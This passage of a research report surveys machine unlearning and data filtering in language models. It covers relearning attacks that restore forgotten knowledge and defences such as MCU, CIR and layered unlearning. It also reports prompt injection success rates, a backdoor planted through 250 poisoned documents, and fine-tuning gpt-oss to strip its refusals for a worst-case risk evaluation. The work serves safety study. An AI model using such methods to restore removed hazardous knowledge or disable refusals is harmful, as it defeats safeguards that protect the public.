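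times what it was, so on average relearning does harm. Stone and Jupp proved a general version of this for linear networks with enough weights to learn every association perfectly. They also simulated a network with 100 weights that learned 100 associations, shrank its weights, and relearned half of the associations. Its average error on the other half rose by an amount that grew with the square of the shrinkage, as their proof predicted. In their earlier work, random noise had produced the opposite result. So whether forgotten facts help each other back depends on how the network forgot them as well as on how similar they are.

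Overlap matters more when many facts share it. If each pair among 629 facts overlaps by 0.6 and the damage runs along the sum of their vectors, relearning 628 of them leaves only about a thousandth of the error on the last one. Most of the damage lies in a direction common to all the facts, so relearning any large group of them repairs it.

This helps explain the recovery found by Deeb and Roger. The answers to their questions were independent, but the questions resemble one another, so their vectors probably overlap a good deal. Overlap is a weaker explanation for the models that regained biology knowledge after training on miscellaneous web pages, which have little in common with biology questions.

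### A shared gate

Now let one number g, the gate, multiply every answer the network gives:

$$y_i = g\,(w \cdot x_i)$$

Suppose two facts don't overlap and the correct answer to both is 1. At first g is 1 and the network answers correctly. Unlearning lowers g to 0.1 without changing w, so both answers fall to 0.1. Someone who sees only the outputs would think the facts were gone, but the weights in w still store them exactly.

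Fine-tuning on fact 2 can correct its answer by raising g or by raising a, the value of w·x₂. The gradient for g is proportional to a, which starts at 1, and the gradient for a is proportional to g, which starts at 0.1, so the gradient for g is ten times as large at the start. If the training steps are small, g² − a² stays at its starting value of −0.99. Training ends when g × a = 1, which gives g ≈ 0.79 and a ≈ 1.27. The answer on fact 1 has risen from 0.1 to 0.79, and its error has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.21, even though the two facts have nothing in common.

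Relearning more facts opens the gate g further, because training on each fact updates the shared g but only that fact's own part of w. With 628 relearned facts, the number Deeb and Roger used, g ends at 0.999 and the model's answer on a fact outside the set is almost perfect.

No language model has a single number that controls all its suppressed knowledge, but some unlearning comes close. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, a stock phrase preceded the name in every answer. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of the phrase times the probability of the name given the phrase. Unlearning mostly lowered the first factor, which suppressed all the names at once, and training on questions about other people raised it again. A habit of giving no usable answer to biology questions could work in a similar way, and ordinary text that trains the model to write normally might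 undo it.

A model that never learned fact 1 behaves differently because its w·x₁ is zero, so its answer to fact 1 stays zero however far the gate opens. If the two facts don't overlap, learning fact 2 doesn't change that answer. With an overlap of 0.6, a network that starts with empty weights and learns that the answer to fact 2 is 1 will answer 0.6 to fact 1. If the right answer to fact 1 is also 1, the error falls to 40 per cent, just as it did after the shared damage. But the answer of 0.6 comes only from the overlap, and if the right answer is −1, it makes the error larger. A fall to 40 per cent is therefore evidence of stored knowledge only if a model that never had the knowledge does worse.

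Filtered models never learned the target knowledge, apart from what slipped past the filter, so they have no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore. This fits the finding that they improved gradually during fine-tuning, while models treated with RMU recovered almost at once.

### What removal would mean in these models

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. In the gate model, suppose the right answer to fact 1 was equally likely to be +1 or −1. Anyone who can read the weights can compute w·x₁ and learn the answer, whatever the value of g, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely answers. It stays at 1 bit even if g is exactly zero and the network answers zero to everything, so a model can pass every behavioural test even though nothing has been removed. The mutual information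 is zero for a model that never trained on the fact or on anything related to it.

The criterion applies only to answers that nobody could guess. Unlearning can be expected to hide whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, but not that it is less than a million years old, because anyone who knows roughly what the organization is can work that out.

Deeb and Roger's test would miss the remaining knowledge if each fact had a separate gate. Retraining on fact 2 would then open only that fact's gate, so no held-out facts would recover, even though the mutual information would still be 1 bit for every fact. Deeb and Roger tried to force this arrangement by deliberately hiding birthdays in a model, but retraining recovered them anyway. This is some evidence that ordinary unlearning tends to produce shared gates, but it comes from one small artificial case.

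### Measuring how far unlearning moves a network

Researchers can look for hidden knowledge by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads facts from the model's activations. Probes can miss much of this knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on RMU models, although specially written prompts can still extract the knowledge. Another approach is to measure how much unlearning has changed the activations and whether fine-tuning changes them back.

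In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues did this for models that received up to 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and program code. For each layer of the original model they found the principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most from text to text. They then measured how far the average activation had moved along the first two, and averaged the result over the L layers:

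$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{i,1}^2 + \Delta_{i,2}^2}$$

where Δᵢ,₁ and Δᵢ,₂ are the movements in layer i. A distance of zero means that the average has not moved in this plane.

The next table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B after 100 requests, averaged over four runs. Relearning was a brief round of fine-tuning on the text the model was supposed to forget. The original model scored 78.9 per cent on this text.

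| Learning rate in unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model's accuracy collapsed but its activations moved fairly little, and relearning restored both. At the highest rate, the activations moved about ten times as far, and relearning restored neither.

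Llama 3 8B Instruct gives a cleaner comparison, because gradient ascent at a low and a high learning rate produced models with nearly the same score on the forgotten text, 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. After relearning, the first scored 73.2 per cent and the second 0.2 per cent. Their distances before relearning were 1.8 and 33.9, so measuring distance distinguished the models when testing their answers could not. The second model had also lost everything it was meant to keep, and relearning did not restore that either, so it would be no use to a developer.

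A single request to forget had much less effect. In Yi-6B, the main direction of the activations barely changed in any layer. Centred kernel alignment, which compares which texts produce similar activations before and after unlearning, stayed close to 1 throughout, where 1 means the pattern is the same. Relearning restored most of the lost accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also ran the repeated requests with four other methods, including RMU. At a learning rate of 0.000005, accuracy on the forgotten text fell to between 15 and 27 per cent, and relearning raised it to between 72 and 79 per cent. At the highest learning rate, accuracy fell below 8 per cent and relearning raised it to between 41 and 61 per cent, so some of these models recovered only partly.

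The distance is of little use for comparing different models. In Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent produced a distance of 40.4, and the model still recovered to 77.0 per cent. The distance also does not always rank methods correctly within one model. NPO at the highest rate moved Llama 3 8B Instruct by only 1.3, and the model recovered to only 43.6 per cent, whereas gradient ascent moved it by 1.8 and it recovered almost completely. A developer could use the distance to compare different strengths of the same method on the same model, but no particular value guarantees that knowledge is gone.

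When a model relearns from the forgotten text itself, its recovery also doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may be learning the text from scratch. This may be why some models ended slightly above their original score. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the features tied to the forgotten text, but extra training on the text used in the test would also raise the score.

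Their comparison of different relearning texts is more informative. Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten text was 0 per cent after gradient ascent, and each column shows its accuracy after relearning. Amounts of relearning text are given as shares of the forget set's size.

| Amount of relearning text | Forgotten text | Text the model should keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
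| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on enough unrelated text restored most of the model's accuracy on the missing abstracts, although that text can't have taught it their contents. A shared gate would produce this result. But the model had also lost its ability to predict ordinary text, and regaining that ability would raise its accuracy on any abstract, including ones it had never seen. Without a comparison model that had never seen the forgotten text, nobody can tell how much of the 65.7 per cent came from general ability.

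Xu and colleagues came closest to targeted and lasting forgetting with WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. They combined it with gradient difference and applied 50 unlearning requests to Yi-6B. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent on the forgotten text and from 65.5 to 55.9 per cent on the text to keep. After fine-tuning on half of the text to keep, the two scores were 46.9 and 58.3 per cent. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B showed similar results when fine-tuned on unrelated text. The result depends on a weak attack, since the relearning text contained none of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. They describe the WAGLE result only as seemingly irreversible.

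They explain the difference between recoverable and ruined models by treating unlearning as a change Eᵢ to the weights Wᵢ of each layer. The change in the network's output is then a sum of terms involving one changed layer, terms involving two, and so on. When the changes are small, only the single-layer terms matter. A small change near the end of the network can then shift the output probabilities a lot while the earlier layers keep working as before. When the changes are large and spread over many layers, the terms with several changed layers add up and the network no longer computes anything useful.

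This account is plausible, but the experiments show only that the distance often predicts recovery, not that it causes recovery. Raising the learning rate increases the distance but also changes nearly everything else about the model, and nobody changed the distance alone.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied individual directions in a model's activations and then intervened on them. They recorded activations on the forget set in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and sorted the principal components by how much of the variation each one accounts for. The first few, which they call dominant, account for most of it, while the many remaining minor components each account for little.

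For each component vₖ they compared the activations before unlearning (hₒ), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after relearning (hᵣ):

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means relearning fully reversed the change along that component, and 0 means it reversed none of it. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change in those but much less in the minor ones. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and three other methods, and for forget sets of different sizes.

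A dominant component is a direction that many texts share, like the common direction of the 629 overlapping facts, and every relearning text pushes the weights back along it. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how fast this happens:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. For the two facts with overlap 0.6, the average variance is 0.8 along their sum and 0.2 along their difference. An attacker who trains on both facts long enough to undo 90 per cent of the change along the sum will undo only 44 per cent of the change along the difference. In a large network the gap can be far wider. At the same point, a component with a hundredth of the variance would have recovered by only about 2 per cent, and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach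 90 per cent.

The derivation treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, which is reasonable only for small changes to those weights. It also assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text.

If the formula is right, developers should unlearn along the minor components. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) does this by removing the mean and the largest principal components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers added MCU to RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes each layer's MLP outputs at right angles to their original direction. They also combined it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method that removes dominant components from each weight update.

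The table shows scores on Deeb and Roger's held-out test, in which the model is retrained on four fifths of the forgotten questions and tested on the rest. Each score is the average probability the retrained model gives to the right option, so random guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
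| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Combining CIR and MCU brought the scores close to chance and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 65.1 per cent to about 64. MCU, which aims the loss away from dominant components, did little by itself, which suggests that changes to those components are not the whole problem. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting weight updates can still affect the dominant components, which may be why MCU needs CIR to filter the updates as well. On the cybersecurity questions, adding SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) to CIR worked better than adding MCU.

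One of their experiments comes closer to a causal test than anything Xu and colleagues did. They ran MLP Breaking with CIR three times, removing the same number of directions from the loss each time and keeping the other settings fixed. The three runs removed the largest components, components from further down the list, and random directions, respectively. After retraining, the cybersecurity scores were 31.6, 36.9 and 37.6 per cent, and the biology scores were 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7 per cent. Removing random directions gave about the same results as CIR without MCU, so only removing the largest components made a difference. This is good evidence that steering the loss away from them causes some of the added resistance, but it doesn't establish that the recovery of dominant components explains all relearning.

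The unlearned models did not all start from the same score, but MCU still had an advantage when the team compared checkpoints that had forgotten about equally well. In that comparison, retraining brought the cybersecurity score to 32.6 per cent with MCU and 38.9 per cent without it.

The samples are small, though. The cybersecurity set has 203 questions and the biology set 144, so a fifth of each is about 41 and 29 questions. A three-point gap on 29 questions is about one question. The results also depend on details of the method. On biology, removing only two directions gave 36.7 per cent after retraining, and leaving the average activation in place gave 35.4 per cent, both worse than CIR without MCU.

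The team also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on the retraining questions. Such an attacker would not need the unlearned model in practice, but the test shows whether the changes are easy to reverse. The attack fully reversed gradient ascent, returning the model to 58.6 per cent on cybersecurity, compared with 35.8 per cent for MLP Breaking with CIR and 28.7 per cent when MCU was added.

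These results are less conclusive about removal than they look. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components carry details specific to individual texts, so retraining on some questions gives no consistent push towards restoring the others. But the same would happen if every answer were still in the weights, each suppressed by a separate gate. Retraining on four fifths of the questions would not open the gates on the remaining fifth, and the score on those would stay near guessing. The attacker who copies activations works from the same four fifths, so that attack would miss the remaining answers too. One test would be to fine-tune the unlearned model on the held-out questions, alongside a model that had never learned them, and see whether the unlearned one picks them up faster.

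## Tests on economic, legal and institutional knowledge

Economic and institutional knowledge includes particular facts, general concepts and skills, which are not equally easy to remove or test. Particular facts include who runs an agency, what a permit costs and when the World Health Organization was founded. General concepts, such as credit, contract and liability, apply to many cases. Skills include negotiating a price and filing an application that the office accepts.

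Experiments have mostly measured knowledge of particular facts, because a fact has a short answer that a tester can mark, and knowing one date rarely reveals another. Multiple-choice exams also test concepts. For example, a student who understands supply could answer a question about the price of bread after a bad harvest without having read about that harvest. But concepts depend on one another, so a model that relearns what a debt is has already learned part of what it needs to understand interest and bankruptcy. This means a held-out test can't easily distinguish recovered knowledge from reasoning.

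Almost no tests cover skills. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test them, and no unlearning or filtering study seems to have asked a model to bargain or fill in a form. Barez and colleagues think unlearning is most workable for removing specific, identifiable data, and are much more doubtful that it can control broad capabilities. If they are right, particular facts are both the easiest knowledge to remove and the easiest to test.

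### Unlearning the economics and law questions of an examination

The most direct test is in an appendix to *The WMDP Benchmark*, where Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make Zephyr 7B forget economics, law or physics while keeping the other subjects of MMLU. They used CUT, an early form of RMU. Their forget sets were paragraphs from openly licensed textbooks, with most of the equations and exercises removed. They tested economics with MMLU's secondary-school questions on micro- and macroeconomics, and law with its questions on international and professional law.

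| Subject to forget | Accuracy on that subject | Accuracy on a related subject to keep | Accuracy on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 36.8% | 58.6% → 56.1% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 32.4% | 58.6% → 50.8% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 33.5% | 58.6% → 56.6% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly all its accuracy above guessing in economics and all of it in law. It also lost accuracy in related subjects. By the same measure, it lost about a tenth of its accuracy in mathematics after unlearning physics, more than two fifths in econometrics after unlearning economics, and more than four fifths in jurisprudence after unlearning law.

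Whether these losses count as damage depends on what the developer wants. Someone building a system that should know nothing about law would want it to lose jurisprudence too. Econometrics is different because it consists largely of statistics, which a system that designs alloys needs. The econometrics loss is also less certain, since the test has only 114 questions on the subject and the drop is ten correct answers.

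The drop in the overall MMLU score includes the forgotten questions themselves. Law accounts for about 1,650 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. If every question counts equally, forgetting them explains about 4 of the 7.8 points lost, and the rest came from other subjects. The same calculation for economics attributes only about one point to other subjects. By this measure, forgetting law harms the rest of the benchmark much more than forgetting economics does.

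The appendix doesn't cover whether unlearned knowledge of economics or law can be recovered. Li, Pan and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack on cybersecurity, where it recovered the unlearned knowledge. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) repeated the economics and law test on Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model, applying a variant of RMU to one layer at a time. At layers 5 to 11, accuracy on law fell from 55.6 per cent to between 21.5 and 26.4, and accuracy on economics fell from 58.0 to between 22.8 and 34.6. At layer 16, law fell only to 46.0 and economics stayed at 58.3, so a developer who tried only that layer could wrongly conclude that economics resists unlearning.

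More recent work has tried to remove particular facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) covers four topics, including Britney Spears's conservatorship, a court-ordered arrangement that put other people in charge of her affairs. On another topic, Steve Jobs's illness, a Llama model gave 88 per cent of the facts correctly across direct, indirect and reversed questions before unlearning. Gradient difference cut this to 16 per cent and JensUn, a newer method, to 4 per cent, but more than four fifths of the replies were gibberish.

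Unlearning also reduced accuracy on related questions. In one group it fell from 52 per cent to 28 after gradient difference and to 36 after JensUn, while two other groups lost between 3 and 7 points. MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original, so a general test would not have revealed the damage. JensUn++, an improved method from the same team, unlearned all four topics together in three models. Even a model that had completely lost the Spears case would still contain general information about courts and guardians, and one newspaper article would supply the missing facts of the case.

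### Whether business knowledge returns

Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of MMLU into ten groups that share little information, then unlearned five and kept five. Retraining on four of the unlearned groups brought back answers in the fifth, with the recovery rate of at least 88 per cent that they report for pretrained facts. Their example MMLU statements include one about whether Bill Clinton was a "transformational" leader and another about the wiring of a wattmeter. They report only combined results for MMLU, so there is no separate figure for business or politics.

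Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on Zephyr 7B in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They included business among the MMLU subjects to forget, and law and the social sciences among those to keep. Researchers have made models forget law, but nobody seems to have published a test of how easily they relearn it.

Layered unlearning is meant to keep retraining on one group of forgotten facts from bringing back the others. The developer divides the forget set into groups A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while being trained to retain B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. Each stage should add its own block, so that undoing the block on C leaves the one on A in place.

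On WMDP, layered unlearning protected against relearning in only one direction. After retraining on C, an ordinary RMU model answered 43 per cent of the questions in A correctly, while a layered one answered 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. Retraining on ordinary text instead of quiz questions raised these figures to 50 and 36 per cent. Layering gave no protection in the opposite direction. After retraining on A, the layered model answered 50 per cent of the questions in C correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary model. Qian and colleagues report similar results for MMLU.

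Layered unlearning in effect blocks access to knowledge with several mechanisms instead of one, so a low held-out score is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. A developer could still unlearn the most sensitive subject first, such as payments, so that retraining on other business topics would not restore it. This helps only against attackers who have no text about payments, and there are probably few of them.

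### Sorting questions by subject

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and control its inputs or outputs. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), a classifier decides whether a question belongs to a forbidden subject, and if so the software garbles the question before the model processes it. On MMLU, the classifier missed none of 628 economics questions and 10 of 1,655 law questions. It wrongly flagged 2 of 833 questions on business ethics, management, marketing, accounting and econometrics, and 8 of 108 on jurisprudence.

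Exam questions are easy to sort because their subjects are clear. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead used indirect questions about TOFU's invented authors. One asked about the career of a Taiwanese author's father, describing her as known for leadership books but not naming her. Both the classifier method and RMU let the forgotten answer through. On such questions, the classifier reduced leaks by 11.2 per cent compared with the original model, and RMU by 6.7 per cent.

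Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, checks the answer as well as the question. The model drafts a reply, a search finds the entries on a list of forbidden facts that most resemble the draft, and a small added module rewrites the reply if it reveals one of them. This reduced leaks by 69.2 per cent. They also applied CURE to the economics and law questions of MMLU.

A list of forbidden facts works well for particular facts but badly for concepts. For example, a good answer to what a grocer should do when frost destroys half the lemon crop requires economics, but the question contains no economic terms. These safeguards also leave the knowledge in the weights, so they protect only a model that the developer runs on its own computers.

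### What filtering would cost

No published pretraining run seems to have filtered out economics, law or government, so any estimate of how much data such a filter would remove has to come from other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for narrow biology topics removed about 8 per cent of documents, and the medical filter in *DETER* removed a fifth of the corpus.

Let p be the share of the corpus that is really about the subject, r the proportion of that text the filter catches, and f the proportion of other text it drops by mistake. Then

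$$\text{share removed} = r\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

The *DETER* filter had r = 0.99, and medicine made up roughly 9 per cent of its corpus. The filter removed a fifth of the corpus, so it must have dropped about 12 per cent of the harmless text (f ≈ 0.12). The table applies the same error rates to larger subjects. The last column assumes a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size O'Brien and colleagues used.

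| Subject's share of the corpus | Total removed | Harmless text removed | Text on the subject that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (medicine) | 20% | 11% | 0.5 billion tokens |
| 15% | 25% | 10% | 0.8 billion tokens |
| 25% | 34% | 9% | 1.4 billion tokens |
| 40% | 47% | 7% | 2.2 billion tokens |

Only the first row is based on a measurement. None of the filtering studies counted how much web text concerns business, law or government, and the count would depend heavily on whether it included passing mentions, such as a price in a recipe. The error rates are probably also too low, because commerce appears in ordinary writing more than medicine does, which would make it harder for a classifier to separate.

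Losing a quarter or a third of the corpus would be serious but tolerable for a developer with text to spare, since Rathi and Radford found that a large enough model can learn the remaining subjects from what is left. The last column is more worrying because, if these subjects make up a quarter of the corpus, a filter that catches 99 per cent of the relevant text still lets through more than four times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to fine-tune their filtered models.

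Filtering out economic and legal text would probably also damage a wider range of neighbouring subjects than filtering out medicine, which mainly hurt biology. Economic and legal text overlaps with history, politics, geography and journalism, and it appears in arithmetic exercises about prices and in much business software. Filtering by token would limit some of this damage.

### What the remaining text gives away

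Even a filter that removed every document about institutions would leave information about them in other writing. For example, a novel might describe a family losing its farm to the bank, a news story might report that a court has frozen a company's assets, and the code for an online shop might mark each order as paid, held or refunded.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) showed that even a clearly bounded text can be spread across many documents. They searched a training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found runs of five or more matching words that covered 94 per cent of the song and came from at least 147 documents. On the web, the lyrics appear in places such as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich.

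They then tested a method in which a developer searches a corpus for text that matches certain songs and books, and unlearns whatever the search finds. With one common search method, the number of passages from those works that the models could reproduce fell by 21 per cent on average across six models. The number from works the models were supposed to keep fell by 23 per cent, so the unlearning wasn't selective. A computer can look up the exact wording of a song or book, but the concept of credit has no fixed wording, so finding every text that teaches it should be harder still.

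It is less clear how well models can deduce things that their training text only implies. The filtered models give some evidence that they deduce little. Rathi and Radford's models, and O'Brien and colleagues' models when tested without answer options, scored near chance on the missing subject although they had read plenty of text on neighbouring ones.

There is less evidence that models can keep or recover knowledge after its removal. Barez and colleagues argue that models can rebuild removed abilities from harmless knowledge, but they don't report an experiment on institutions. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models completed passages word for word after researchers had removed exact matches from the training data, which at least shows that deleting the obvious sources can fail.

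Findings about medical knowledge may not apply to economic knowledge. Characters in a novel about an epidemic fall ill without seeing the virus, so the novel contains little virology. Institutions work largely through what people say and do, so a novel about a bankruptcy shows the lender's demand, the missed payment and the auction in order, often with somebody explaining why each happened. A capable model should be able to learn a good deal about debt from such scenes, even without training on a textbook.

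This applies to concepts and perhaps to some skills, such as haggling, which is common in fiction. It doesn't apply to most particular facts, because a model can't deduce this year's filing fee or the current registrar's name from general text about courts. Size probably matters as well. The largest filtered model in these experiments had only 6.9 billion weights. Larger models might deduce much more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

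### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

A few research groups have trained language models only on text written before a chosen year, mainly to study history. These models allow a cleaner test than models trained on topic-filtered text. If the corpus stops in 1940, it contains no account of the World Health Organization, so researchers don't need a classifier to find documents that mention it. Later text gets in mainly through misdated documents, such as an old book with a modern introduction.

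A tester could give this model a page about the WHO and ask questions of increasing difficulty. Some answers would be on the page, such as the founding year. Other questions, such as what a member state might object to, would require the model to combine the page with its existing knowledge of treaties, quarantine and the health work of the League of Nations. These harder questions would show how well a model can reason about an institution that is new to it. The unlearning and filtering studies do not include such a test.

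Jha and colleagues provide a small piece of related evidence. They searched for songs in a corpus older than the songs and found about 20 per cent of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" in runs of seven or more words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Later institutions also inherit old material. The WHO took over ideas and functions from earlier bodies, so a model trained on text up to 1940 would have learned about many of its parts.

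Date-limited models provide little evidence about the removal of concepts, because a model trained on text up to 1940 still knows what credit, contracts and liability are. It lacks knowledge of particular institutions and later inventions, so it is a good stand-in for a model that has lost facts but a poor one for a model that was never supposed to learn how commerce works.

### How many words an escrow account takes

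The difference between lacking a term and lacking a subject shows up in a small example. Suppose a model has never come across escrow. Thirty words are enough to explain it:

With an escrow account, a third party holds a buyer's money, pays it to the seller once agreed conditions are met, and returns it to the buyer if they are not.

Suppose a buyer puts 2,000 euros into escrow for a machine. A model that has read the definition of escrow can work out that the buyer gets the money back if the machine never arrives. It can also work out why a seller might like the arrangement, since the money is set aside before the machine ships. If the machine arrives with a scratch, a careful model should notice that the outcome depends on the agreed conditions and not on the definition alone.

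Other questions can't be answered from the thirty words, such as who pays the agent's fee, which companies may offer the service, how long the buyer has to complain and what happens to the money if the agent goes bankrupt. The answers vary by country and agent. The agent's terms of service and a page of the relevant law would supply most of them, but would add a few thousand words.

The definition also relies on the concepts of a buyer, a seller, money and an agreed condition, which a broad filter might have removed as well. Explaining forty such concepts in thirty words each would take only 1,200 words, but each explanation has to use words that already mean something to the model. No experiment has tested whether a model could build up a subject from definitions alone.

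Skill would be the hardest part to supply. A person who handles such payments for a living knows how to word a condition so that both sides accept it, when to insist on an inspection, and what a fraudulent escrow service looks like. A model could read written advice on all of this, but none of the multiple-choice tests can measure whether reading it would let the model act on it in a real negotiation.

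## Released and deployed systems that take in outside information

A deployed system can learn about escrow without anyone intending to teach it. A supplier may write in a quotation that the deposit goes into an escrow account and explain the term in a footnote, and the system reads the footnote along with the rest of the quotation. Text like this reaches a model by several routes after training, and these routes differ mostly in how long the effect lasts.

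### Routes into a working system

An engineer who writes "find a cheaper nickel alloy and order two kilograms by Friday" tells the system that alloys have prices and that somebody sells samples. The task description stops affecting the system when the software clears the context.

Search tools and document stores also add information to the context, but clearing the context achieves less here because the system can retrieve the same information again. A system with a search tool can use any information the tool can reach, provided it searches for it.

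Stored memory lasts until somebody deletes it, and it often condenses its sources. A system that reads forty pages of a supplier's terms might save one line, "ships only after a deposit". That line takes a few tokens to reload, and a filter for commercial knowledge could easily miss it because it looks like a note about one supplier.

Fine-tuning on records of use changes every copy of the model that the developer then deploys. Nobody can delete one lesson from the weights as they could delete a note, and returning to an earlier version also discards everything else the model has learned since. The model can learn about commerce even if the records contain no text about it. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of training it to predict text. If they reward the alloy designer whenever a sample arrives on time, it may learn by trial and error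 to handle suppliers better.

Outsiders write much of what these systems read, and some of them write it to manipulate the system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiles developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text designed to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time. The report also cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. That research concerned hidden triggers rather than knowledge, but a developer who fine-tunes on usage records also trains on text that strangers supplied.

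### How much text arrives, and what a token is worth

A busy system can quickly take in as much text as the relearning experiments used. Suppose that one copy of the alloy designer reads 400,000 tokens a day, about fifty long documents, and that 2 per cent of this, or 8,000 tokens, concerns prices, contracts or permits. These numbers are invented, and real systems will differ widely. The table shows how long the system would take to read as much text about the missing subject as each of three fine-tuning experiments used.

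| Fine-tuning experiment | Tokens | One copy | 1,000 copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, parity on medical text (*DETER*) | 0.10 million | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| Document filtering with suppression, parity on medical text (*DETER*) | 2.09 million | 9 months | 6 hours |
| Filtered biology, models still resistant (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million | 104 years | 38 days |

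Unlearned models need much less text to relearn what was removed. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies that reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. If each example has 100 tokens, that is at most 10,000 tokens, which one copy of a model would read in a little over a day.

The last column matters only if the developer collects the records of all the copies and fine-tunes on them. A thousand copies with frozen weights could read 8 million tokens a day on the subject, but nothing would carry over to the next day except what the software had saved.

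Reading text in context also affects a model differently from training on it. A model with the sentence "the customs form costs 40 euros" in its context can quote the price at once. Fine-tuning on the sentence makes the price slightly more probable after those words, but a single pass is probably not enough for the model to recall it later, and many repetitions might be needed.

Fine-tuning has the advantage over reading in context for learning a whole subject because its effects accumulate. If a model trains on 8,000 tokens on Monday and another 8,000 on Tuesday, both sessions change its weights. Text read in context accumulates only if the software stores it, and the model must then load it again, which takes up context space that the task needs.

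A working system may also not need to reach parity on text. To place an order, it only has to find the price and the right address, not predict the prose of contract lawyers. So 100,000 tokens is not a safety margin against a system that can read the information it needs. A few paragraphs could still help even where 305 million tokens failed to restore the biology, since the same filtered models answered well with an abstract in the prompt.

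Unlearned models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning on ordinary web pages, which restored their lost knowledge. If a developer had relied on unlearning to remove knowledge of commerce, routine fine-tuning on records about alloys might restore it, even if those records never mentioned a price.

### What developers report about filtered models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Before pretraining, OpenAI removed hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing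 time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. Scores rose on many tests, partly because the model now rarely refused.

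The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse. On four biology benchmarks, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level, at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

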